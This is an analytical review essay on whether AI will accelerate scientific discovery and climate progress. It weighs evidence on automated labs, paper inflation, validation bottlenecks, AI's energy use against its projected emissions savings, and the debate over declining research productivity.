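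Automated laboratories are another way to raise K, and several groups are building them for materials research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. But the essay also says that such laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields.

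AI could also help researchers choose better experiments. Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates, and Google's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate, but they illustrate how thinking can partly replace experiments.

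The gain from choosing better candidates to test also has a limit. If one test in twenty currently succeeds, perfect choices would produce at most twenty times as many successes from the same number of tests, and if one in three succeeds, at most three times as many. The gain is therefore largest in fields where most experiments fail because people chose the wrong candidate. It is smaller where they fail because of poor equipment, or where even a successful design needs years of testing.

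### More papers without more knowledge

All these calculations assume that scientists use AI to learn more. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt this in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). The number of papers has grown exponentially, but they read several studies as showing that progress has stagnated. They call this the "production-progress paradox" and think AI could widen the gap.

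Universities and funders reward researchers for publishing a lot, which gives them good reason to use AI to write more papers. Some researchers also use machine learning without understanding its pitfalls. Kapoor and Narayanan identified more than 600 papers affected by errors in how scientists had used it. Competition will not necessarily correct the problem. They argue in *Could AI slow science?* that science is better than markets at rewarding truth but worse at coping with a sudden change in technology.

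More papers can leave scientists worse informed. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 60% are sound. AI then triples the total to 3,000, but only 40% are sound. The field now produces 1,200 sound papers a year instead of 600. But a scientist who has time to read only 200 a year, and can't tell in advance which are sound, now reads about 80 sound papers instead of 120. A reliable way to find the sound papers would reverse this result, so the argument depends on whether filtering improves as fast as writing.

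Filtering currently relies on peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before publication, and AI makes their job harder. Google DeepMind reports that good writing no longer helps reviewers pick out good work. AI agents also have no careers to lose if they produce false results. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a 2026 position paper, says that peer review assumes human authors whom others can question and punish.

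Funders also seem to reward safe ideas. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites evidence that the US National Institutes of Health is more likely to fund proposals written with AI's help, even though these proposals differ less from earlier research.

Scientists may also repeat failed experiments that they never hear about. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) simulates what happens if AI leads to fewer of these failures being shared. In the simulation, other scientists see 25% of the negative results from human research but only 15% of those from fully automated research. A mixture of people and AI then produces more knowledge than full automation, and the best share of AI is lower in fields that already have plenty of evidence. The researchers did not fit the simulation to data, so it shows how automation could backfire but not how likely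 that is.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI could slow science down. This would happen only if the harm from errors and wasted attention exceeded the value of everything AI helps scientists discover. They describe ways this could happen but do not show that it has.

### Validation becomes the scarce step

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published their findings, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's own first. According to Google DeepMind, having that idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis because his team had already done the experiments. Anyone without those results would still have needed a great deal of laboratory work to test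 the five hypotheses.

Like Stanford HAI, Google DeepMind finds that AI can propose more ideas than scientists can test. It adds that the gap is widening in most fields. This concession is significant because the company has little reason to play down what its products can do.

If a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year, a longer list of candidates helps only if it improves the choice of which 100 to test. A reliable ranking of a thousand candidates is more useful for this than a million mediocre suggestions. Agents therefore need to estimate how likely their suggestions are to be wrong. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, but nobody has worked out how to make agents' confidence estimates as reliable for open-ended scientific claims.

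AI can do some of the checking itself. In mathematics, AI agents can write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check them. Google's Aletheia uses one system to write proofs in ordinary language and another to look for flaws and send the proofs back for correction. It solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a February 2026 contest. But Thang Luong, who led the project, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them.

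AI could also help reviewers find mistakes, such as faulty statistics, in papers from other fields. But it cannot determine from the text whether a new catalyst works, so a person or robot still has to make and test the catalyst.

### Why better AI might encourage smaller steps

AI could also change which questions scientists choose. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Joshua Gans, 2025) models science as a line of questions, such as the effects of a drug at every possible dose. Scientists know the answers at a few points, and the answers in between are less certain when the gap is wider. In this model, AI can fill a gap perfectly if it is narrow enough, but it cannot predict anything beyond the last known point.

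A scientist who wants to extend knowledge has to decide how far beyond what is already known to go. Without AI, a new result at distance d is worth d − d²/(6q) to the people who use it, for distances up to 3q. Here q is the most uncertainty they will accept when acting on an estimate. The second term is the value lost to uncertainty about everything in between. If AI can fill the gap, the result is worth d.

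Weak AI makes no difference, because scientists would have to take tiny steps to benefit from it. Highly capable AI encourages them to take larger steps than before. With AI of intermediate ability, scientists may take smaller steps so that AI can fill the gaps, which Gans calls "working to the AI". For example, researchers who would normally raise a drug's dose by 50–70% between tests might settle for 30–40% if that is the widest gap AI can fill.

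This middle range exists only if research is cheap enough. When research costs almost nothing, scientists without AI go nearly as far as 3q, where a result is worth 1.5q. With AI that can fill a gap of 1.5q, they can get the same value by going half as far, so AI with a range between 1.5q and 3q makes them less ambitious.

Gans considers smaller steps in science an efficiency gain, because people get perfect answers across the whole gap instead of uncertain answers across a wider one. In *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), he finds that when ideas are getting harder to find, AI with a modest range can raise economic growth by encouraging incremental work. AI with a very wide range can slow growth, because scientists leave larger gaps between the things they know.

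Those results concern AI that helps people use scientific knowledge. Another version of *A Quest for AI Knowledge* adds AI that helps scientists do research, and finds that it encourages them to stay within established areas because it makes work there cheaper. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies for a different reason. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps competitors replace each invention with a better one sooner, so the invention earns money for a shorter time. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may prefer quick, modest improvements. Total progress can still speed up if those improvements come often enough.

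The evidence on how AI affects scientists' choice of topics is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite one study in which the range of topics narrowed as scientists adopted AI. They also cite research by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein in which better predictions from AlphaFold 2 drew scientists towards a neglected area. After AlphaFold 2 was released, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures.

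### Which fields each argument fits

The weak-links argument fits best where tests are long, expensive and hard to run in parallel. Benjamin Jones gives drug development and particle physics as examples. In energy, the argument applies to fusion reactors and to tests of how long batteries last. It fits catalysts and solar cell materials less well when a laboratory can make many small samples and test them quickly. It applies least to pure mathematics and much of software design, where Jones thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously.

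Kapoor and Narayanan's argument fits academic fields where careers depend on publications and results are much harder to check than to produce. Computer-generated lists of promising materials are an obvious example. The argument is weaker for a company that makes batteries, because its customers pay for cells that work, regardless of how many hypotheses or papers came first.

Gans's models suit questions whose answers change smoothly between known points, such as how an alloy's properties vary with its composition. For these questions, a few well-chosen measurements and a good AI model could save a lot of laboratory work. Gans's models are less useful for understanding the search for an entirely new way to store energy, where researchers may not know which measurements to make.

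## The case that climate progress depends on policy and building, not discovery

Many climate campaigners and energy analysts think the speed of discovery matters less than how quickly countries build what engineers have already invented. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* that the necessary technology already exists and that AI cannot fix most of the problems that keep countries from meeting their targets. It accepts that AI may help people develop new solutions, but thinks the world can't wait for them.

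### Technologies without buyers

A better solar cell would not speed up grid connections for the US energy projects already waiting for them. In 2025, developers had more than 1,700 gigawatts (GW) of solar, wind and storage projects in the queue, according to Lawrence Berkeley Lab figures in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026), a memo from the clean energy group CleanEcon. By comparison, the whole world added a record 800 GW of renewable capacity that year, according to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*. The queue overstates what developers would build, because they often apply for more connections than they expect to use.

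The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 640 energy technologies from first concept to wide use. About 115 of them are on sale but not yet used at significant scale, and almost 80 of those reached the market more than five years ago, according to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). Around half involve hydrogen, carbon capture, or efficiency and electrification in buildings. About 40% of the technologies still in development have moved up at least one stage since 2020, compared with 20% of those already on sale by then.

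The IEA's explanations are mostly economic and legal. Landlords have little reason to pay for insulation that lowers their tenants' bills. Grid regulations discourage network companies from taking risks with new equipment, so they keep buying older designs. Several kinds of carbon capture work, but polluters have little incentive to pay for them. In each case, faster research would add to the technologies that people already aren't buying.

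### Promises and delay

Noah Gordon, writing in Jacobin, fears that hopes for AI will revive an old argument for waiting. He compares Huang's advice to "lean into AI" with the economist William Nordhaus's early models, which heavily discounted future damage. At a discount rate of 5% a year, for example, $1,000 of damage in fifty years counts as about $87 today. In 2013 Nordhaus also assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. Gordon says newer models used by the IPCC rely on carbon removal growing a thousandfold within two or three decades, although nobody makes money from it.

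Gordon accepts that AI might produce extraordinary breakthroughs well before mid-century, but he objects that political relations may not change quickly enough for people to use those breakthroughs in time. He adds that competition may prevent well-meaning AI companies from slowing down, and he would put AI under public control.

Delaying an existing technology adds as much CO2 as speeding up a similar new one by the same amount of time would prevent. If a government waits ten years to introduce a measure that would prevent 5 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions a year, a better technology would have to prevent an extra 50 billion tonnes to make up for the wait. If it had only a 50% chance of working, it would have to prevent an extra 100 billion tonnes to do so on average. Waiting could still save money if the new technology were much cheaper, but governments can install existing technology now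 and switch later.

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues (2026) go further than Gordon and doubt that the most powerful AI will arrive in time. They argue that nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They also expect fossil fuels to supply most of the extra energy for the race to build it.

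They call the expectation of imminent AGI baseless, which is too strong. The lack of a precise plan makes the date uncertain but doesn't show that AGI is far away, and AI's recent results in mathematics count against their confidence. But their warning about emissions doesn't depend on this forecast, because the extra emissions have already begun, while the benefits of a future AGI remain uncertain.

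### How well companies support their climate claims

For *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), climate and energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined the evidence behind claims that AI will reduce emissions. He searched for prominent publications that made such claims and chose eight. In September and October 2025 he identified 154 separate claims in them, then recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited for each.

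Only 26% of the claims cited published academic work, and 36% cited nothing. Another 29% cited corporate publications, and 8% cited news media, campaign groups, other institutions or unpublished papers. Joshi traced Google's repeated claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030 to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its "experience with clients". Google also linked its solar mapping tool to 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions, but that figure included all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels, some of which people would have installed without the tool.

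Environmental organisations including Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth commissioned and published the study, according to the Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). The foundation co-published the study, and its headline calls 74% of the industry's claims unproven. That percentage includes every claim without a published academic source, but an uncited claim can still be true. Some of these claims also came from the IEA and academic economists, not from the industry. The sample is narrow, since four of the eight sources came from Microsoft or one of its executives and two were chapters of the same IEA report. Joshi did not examine the mathematical models behind the largest estimates.

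Joshi's other main finding is that 97% of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition. Only four concerned general-purpose chatbots, which he expects to cause most of the growth in electricity use. He concludes that companies cannot use the benefits of one technology to justify the emissions of another. This is a good objection to many existing claims, but it applies less well to future research. Joshi counts narrowly trained language models as traditional AI, but an agent that designs battery experiments may run on the same large model as a chatbot. If such agents produced important discoveries, the benefits and the electricity use would come from the same technology.

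### What cheaper technology changes

The strongest reply to the policy-first view is that political support for climate policy depends partly on the price of clean products. Suppose, using invented figures, that clean steel costs $150 a tonne more than ordinary steel and each tonne avoids 1.5 tonnes of CO2. A government would need a carbon price of $100 a tonne of CO2, or an equivalent subsidy, to make clean steel competitive. If research cut the extra cost to $30, a carbon price of $20 would be enough, and far more governments might accept that. The same relationship applies to any clean product that costs more than a polluting one.

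*What Was Climate Politics?* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2026) argues that technological advances and action by individual states are decisively overtaking international climate negotiations. It points to the boom in clean energy technology, which China dominates. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reports that solar and battery deployment in 2025 roughly reached the pace the IEA's original net-zero scenario set for 2030. The IEA credits mass manufacturing and falling costs for much of the growth in renewables and electric cars.

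The history of the lithium-ion battery supports both sides. Governments paid for early research in the 1970s, and the UK government funded the first patent in 1981, according to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). Much of the improvement came after the battery was on sale, when policies promoting electric vehicles gave companies a reason to improve it. Larger markets then encouraged more research. The IEA now tracks fourteen battery chemistries, nearly three times as many as in 2020. Policy can therefore speed up discovery as well as deployment, and discoveries can make technologies cheaper for governments to support.

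Some sectors still lack affordable options. In the IEA's 2021 plan for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, technologies not yet on the market delivered nearly half of the emissions cuts in 2050. That share fell to around 35% in the 2023 update, according to Energy Connects' *IEA updates Net Zero Roadmap showing greater ambition and implementation*. This suggests that existing technologies can deliver most of the cuts, but the remaining third is too large to ignore. The 35% figure also understates the need for research, because a product can be on the market and still be too expensive for most buyers.

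In steelmaking, for example, hydrogen can replace coal, and cheap renewable electricity could make it competitive in parts of the United States, China and India. In Europe and Japan, production would still cost 50–80% more than elsewhere, according to REglobal's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026*, a summary of an IEA report. Several pioneering projects in low-emission steel and in capturing CO2 from the air have needed emergency funding or cut jobs. Fusion is further behind because neither its materials nor its fuel cycle is ready for larger plants.

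Yet governments and investors are directing little money to some of these gaps. They have set aside about $60 billion for large energy demonstration projects this decade, but only 17% for sectors such as heavy industry and long-distance transport, according to Oil Review Middle East's *IEA report highlights role of innovation in advancing energy goals*. Public spending on energy research fell by about 2% in 2025, to $55 billion. AI could suggest cheaper ways to make steel, but somebody would still have to pay for the first plants.

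### AI's emissions and possible savings

*Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published by the IEA in April 2026, compares AI's energy use with its possible savings. Its figures include projections, which are what the IEA expects to happen under its assumptions about policy and technology, and potentials, which are what could happen if companies adopted AI much more widely.

| Quantity | IEA figure | Kind of figure |
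|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres in 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) | Estimate of recent use |
| Electricity used by data centres in 2030 | about 950 TWh, around 3% of world electricity | Projection |
| Data centre emissions in 2035 | about 350 million tonnes | Projection |
| Extra energy demand from AI-driven economic growth in 2035 | 1–4% | Model result that depends on how widely people use AI |
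| Energy savings from AI by 2035 | over 13 exajoules (EJ), 3% of world final energy use | Potential, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption |

The electricity and emissions figures cover all data centres, including those that store files and stream video. The 950 TWh of electricity is about 3.4 EJ, or less than 1% of the energy that people and businesses consume. The projected 350 million tonnes of emissions would also be less than 1% of today's fossil CO2 emissions, but data centres' emissions would be rising when they need to fall. If AI is adopted rapidly, those emissions could reach 500 million tonnes, according to IEA staff writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication. They think people have overstated both the danger that AI will greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it.

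AI's energy demand is hard to forecast because efficiency and use are both changing quickly. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But reasoning, video generation and work by agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025.

The source of the electricity matters too. Haq reports that by October 2026 US developers had proposed more than 115 GW of gas plants for data centres that would bypass the grid. These proposals are a poor guide to how much will be built. The IEA expects gas plants built on site to supply only about 15–27 GW to data centres worldwide by 2030, and it found that about a fifth of the US projects it tracked had begun clearing land or building. But New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) argues that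 every new gas plant is one too many for the climate, even if demand for AI falls short of the forecasts.

The same article argues that spending on data centres diverts money from clean energy. Venture capital figures partly support this. AI companies attracted almost 30% of all venture funding in 2025, while funding for energy start-ups fell for the third year in a row, to $27 billion. The IEA found that large general funds had shifted their attention from energy to AI, but higher interest rates and a decline in funding for electric transport also contributed to the fall.

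In 2025 the IEA estimated that existing AI applications could prevent 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2035, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years*. That is four times the projected emissions from data centres. If savings rise in proportion to adoption, companies would have to achieve a quarter of the potential savings to offset those emissions.

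The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption of AI tools, and that their total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier. Scattered data and cybersecurity concerns also hold them back. Achieving the savings therefore depends partly on policy and deployment, even though the tools already exist.

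### A larger estimate and its assumptions

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut annual greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent by 2035. They examined only three sectors, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. Nicholas Stern is an economist at the London School of Economics, and several of his coauthors work at the consultancy Systemiq.

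The researchers rated each clean technology's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green. They converted these ratings into a market share with an S-shaped curve based on how similar technologies had spread. To represent AI's effect, they improved some ratings. For instance, better-tasting plant proteins make meat substitutes more attractive, so consumption rises. They also estimated efficiency gains for power and vehicles.

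| Sector | Main assumptions about AI | Annual cut in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Better grid management raises the share of solar and wind capacity in use by up to 20% | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins reach 18–33% of the market instead of 8–14%, or 27–50% in the most ambitious case | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | People share more journeys, and adoption of electric vehicles rises by 25–28 percentage points | 0.5–0.6 |

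The model calculates what would follow if AI made these improvements, so it isn't evidence that AI will make them. The power estimate looks optimistic, because forecasting can help grid operators waste less renewable electricity but can't increase the amount of wind. For the whole 20% gain to come from avoiding waste, operators would have to be wasting about a sixth of the possible output today. Alternative proteins also account for more than half of the upper estimate of 5.4 billion tonnes.

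Much of the saving, about 2.2 billion tonnes in every case, comes from grid management and shared journeys, which do not require new scientific discoveries. The estimate is therefore better evidence that AI could help existing technologies work well than that faster science would cut emissions.

Stern and colleagues compare their estimated savings with 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes of emissions from data centres and AI. The savings would exceed the top of that range even without the food sector. But they left out rebound effects and any use of AI that increases emissions elsewhere, such as helping oil companies extract more fuel. Other researchers cannot easily check the work, because the data are not openly available. Stern and colleagues also argue for government action, because markets alone may not direct AI towards these uses.

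### Rebound effects

A rebound effect is extra consumption caused by an efficiency gain that reduces the saving. If AI makes cars use 20% less fuel per kilometre but cheaper travel leads people to drive 10% further, total fuel use falls by only 12%. If they drive 25% further, the saving disappears. Self-driving cars could have a similar effect by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, according to the IEA.

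AI could also raise energy use by making people richer. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would increase energy demand by 1–4%, which is similar to the potential saving of 3%. The comparison is rough because the two percentages use slightly different measures of energy, but the full savings would more than offset the low end of the growth estimate and fall short of the high end. Wider use of AI could increase both the savings and the growth, so the savings may be hard to obtain without the growth.

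AI-driven growth would add little CO2 if clean sources supplied all the extra energy. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than this growth does. Stern and colleagues add that rebounds, where energy savings lead to new energy use, can sometimes help, for example if people use the saved energy to run carbon capture. Nobody has yet combined all these effects into a reliable estimate of AI's net impact.

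### Where the three positions part

People can agree that clean technology needs both invention and construction, whether they expect AI to deliver a century of research in a decade, think experiments and incentives will limit the gain, or put policy first. They disagree about how much slow invention and slow construction each hold back progress.

If research was already slowing down before AI, with each advance taking more researchers than the last, some of AI's contribution will only offset that decline. A large gain in confirmed discoveries from AI so far would count against the view that slow experiments limit progress, while a surge in papers alone would fit the fears about incentives.

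Any gain in research speed from AI has to extend to energy research, where physical tests are slow. Its effect on the climate then depends on how fast the results spread. If a new technology needs decades to reach wide use, even a remarkable discovery in 2035 would do little to reduce emissions before mid-century, and policies that speed up construction would matter more.

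## Whether research was slowing down before AI

To judge whether AI has sped up research, we need to know how fast research was progressing before. If each researcher's contribution was already shrinking, a field that keeps its old pace after adopting AI has still gained something. Past research also offers the best evidence on how much progress extra effort produces. In the idea production function, this amount depends on the exponents λ and β, which economists have to estimate from decades when nearly all the extra effort was human.

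### More researchers for the same growth

The best-known evidence of a slowdown comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked. Their data are in a 2017 working paper of the same title. They estimate the number of researchers working on a technology by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment. This method also allows for a fall in average talent as a profession grows, because less able researchers earn less and so count for less.

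Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises performance by a fixed percentage. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their study.

Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They treat this as a constant growth rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and found that it rose 18-fold over the period. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, fell 18-fold. That is a decline of 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years. If research productivity had stayed constant, the extra effort would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, and the number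 of transistors would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

Across the industry, the fall ranges from 8-fold, if each company's research spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, to 26-fold on a broader definition of spending. The economists included early firms such as Fairchild because leaving them out would exaggerate the rise in research effort.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly, even though chips were unusually easy to keep improving. Productivity fell by about 7% a year while performance rose by 35%, so β, the ratio of the two rates, was 0.2. Each doubling of the number of transistors reduced the growth from a given effort by only about 13%. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, so each doubling of the technology level reduces the growth from a given effort by more than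 90%. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 2.4 is lower partly because they allow for duplicated work.

This difference strongly affects how much AI could speed up a field. With λ at 1, research effort growing by 10% a year would sustain growth of 50% a year in a field like chips, but only about 3% a year in a field with a β of 3.4. The study covers no energy technologies, so we can't tell from it where batteries or solar cells fall in this range.

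| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, including research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| Cancer deaths, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Down 5-fold |
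| Heart disease deaths, clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Down 25-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on US farms roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Research on breeding and genetic modification grew many times over in the same period. How far research productivity fell depends on which research is counted. For corn, including work on pesticides and herbicides reduces the rise in research effort from 23-fold to about 5-fold, and the fall in research productivity from 52-fold to 12-fold. For cotton, including that work turns the fall in research productivity into a rise, the only one among the study's main results.

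Medicine needs a different measure because life expectancy has grown by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimate how many years of life have been saved by falling death rates from a disease, and divide this by the number of publications on it. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research on a disease can become easier before it becomes harder.

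The medical evidence is weaker than the evidence on chips. Publications are a poor measure of research effort, because their number can rise when publishing becomes easier or more rewarding. If effort is measured by all publications on cancer, instead of just those on clinical trials, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold. For new drugs, research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but a run of approvals had reduced the decline since 1970 to 5-fold by 2014.

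Even if every existing technology gets harder to improve, the economy could keep growing without much extra research effort by inventing new ones, as electric power followed steam. To allow for this, the economists also looked at total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and machines do not explain. Research effort in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while total factor productivity grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1930s. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. It halved about every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

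On that trend, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would replace 13 years of growth in the number of researchers. That would be valuable, but it would maintain the old growth rate for 13 years rather than permanently double it.

The 41-fold figure is a rough estimate. The measure of US research spending includes software, books, music and films, and it leaves out foreign research that Americans benefit from. The figure also assumes that λ is 1, meaning that no work is duplicated. If λ were 0.5, research productivity would have fallen about 8.5-fold. The decline itself is harder to dispute than its size, because growth has not risen with research effort by any reasonable measure.

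Research may have slowed partly because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could ease this burden by making existing knowledge easier to search and by letting small teams do work that used to need large ones. Bloom and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that companies are spending more of their research money on defending their market position. AI could increase that kind of research without producing much progress.

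### More patents for each research dollar

Growth is an indirect measure of ideas, because a good invention can fail to raise output for many reasons. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead. It links US patents to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021 to study how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth.

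One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. The link between extra spending and patents also grew stronger. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research spending by 10% later got about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s it got 4.6% more. These are correlations, so they do not prove that the spending produced the patents. But if something else was increasing both, its influence must have grown over time to explain the trend.

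More patents may not mean more good ideas, so the economists also counted "breakthrough" patents and citations by other companies. A breakthrough patent has wording that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors followed it. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell sharply, but were still higher at the end of the period than at the start.

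Some of Fort and colleagues' results do suggest that research became less productive. Among publicly listed companies, patents per dollar of research spending fell. Bloom and colleagues had checked their case studies against the same kind of companies and found that research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. However, listed companies now hold a smaller share of US patents, and manufacturers' share has dropped from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30%, so studies limited to either group miss much of the newer invention in software and services. Fort and colleagues also tested whether companies were getting fewer patents than their research effort would predict. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of these used the most obvious measures, patents granted and research spending.

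In the second half of their study, they found that companies whose patent stocks grow faster still tend to have faster growth in sales per worker. In the first five-year period, a company whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that patents do not explain has weakened. In every five-year period from 1982 to 2007, factors other than patents and employment added between 4 and 19 percentage points to the sales growth of companies with patents. In the next two periods, they subtracted 3 points and then 1. These factors had also reduced growth between 1977 and 1982, so the recent weakness is a fall from a peak, not part of a steady decline.

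### How both studies can be right

Suppose a dollar of research produces 50% more patents than it used to, but the stock of existing patents has tripled. In percentage terms, the dollar now adds half as much to the stock (1.5 ÷ 3). Fort and colleagues would record a 50% rise in research productivity, while Bloom and colleagues would record a 50% fall. This happens when β in the idea production function is between 0 and 1, so that each unit of effort produces more new ideas than before, but too few to maintain the same percentage growth.

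Fort and colleagues report that the percentage growth rate of the total US patent stock has also risen, with large ups and downs. This counts against a steady decline in patenting. But companies' research spending rose 2.9-fold over the same period, so the growth rate would also have had to rise 2.9-fold to keep research productivity, measured by percentage growth, constant.

The different ways of adjusting research spending do not explain the disagreement. Bloom's team divides spending by skilled wages, while Fort's team adjusts it for consumer prices. Skilled wages generally rise faster than consumer prices, so if Fort's team had divided by wages, it would have found an even larger increase in patents per unit of research.

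A more serious problem is that patents cover only some ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and they may patent more or less readily as the law changes or as software replaces machinery. The stable link between patents and growth makes it less likely that patents have become worthless, but it doesn't show what happened to unpatented ideas. Patent counts are therefore good evidence that corporate laboratories have not become less inventive, but weaker evidence that progress takes no more effort than it used to.

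A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk uses an early draft of Fort's paper to argue that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. Bloom's team measured farm research by the yields that farmers achieved. If breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate and research would appear to be failing. The essay cites evidence that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones, and that companies now catch up with their industry's leaders more slowly. It suggests market power, regulation and poor investment decisions as possible causes.

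The essay overstates part of its case. It says companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, but the 2026 version of the paper describes a surge followed by a fall to somewhat above the starting level. Weak markets are also a poor explanation for Moore's Law. Chip makers found plenty of buyers for each new generation, yet they still needed 18 times as much research to maintain the same rate of growth. Castellacci and colleagues note that critics have challenged both the original claim and the rival explanations.

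The two diagnoses have different implications for AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank that employs one of Fort's coauthors, points out that if low output per researcher is the main constraint, adding a huge number of AI researchers is the right remedy. If the constraint lies in markets, those researchers would produce inventions that companies are slow to use. The IEA found energy technologies that were on sale but barely used, which suggests that slow adoption is a real problem in energy, whatever has happened to research productivity.

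### Exponential growth in papers and technologies

Arguments that science is speeding up often use charts of exponential growth. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, drew some of the first in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that most measures of the size of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. *Growth rates of modern science* (2021) updated his work and estimated that the number of publications had grown by about 4.1% a year, doubling every 17 years.

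Price also showed that the number of scientists was growing exponentially. He estimated that 80–90% of all scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. If the number of people entering science doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45 years, seven eighths of all scientists in history (about 88%) are still working. More scientists wrote more papers, which can happen without any individual becoming more productive.

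Publications have grown by 4.1% a year and US research effort by 4.3%. The comparison is rough, because the publication figure covers the whole world over a much longer period, but it doesn't suggest that publications have grown much faster than research effort.

The number of transistors per chip and the yields of major crops fit the same pattern. Both grew exponentially while companies and governments kept paying for more research. The extra researchers did not raise the growth rate, so the economists conclude that progress got harder. Some improvements are slower than exponential. Record female life expectancy, measured in whichever country had the highest, has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

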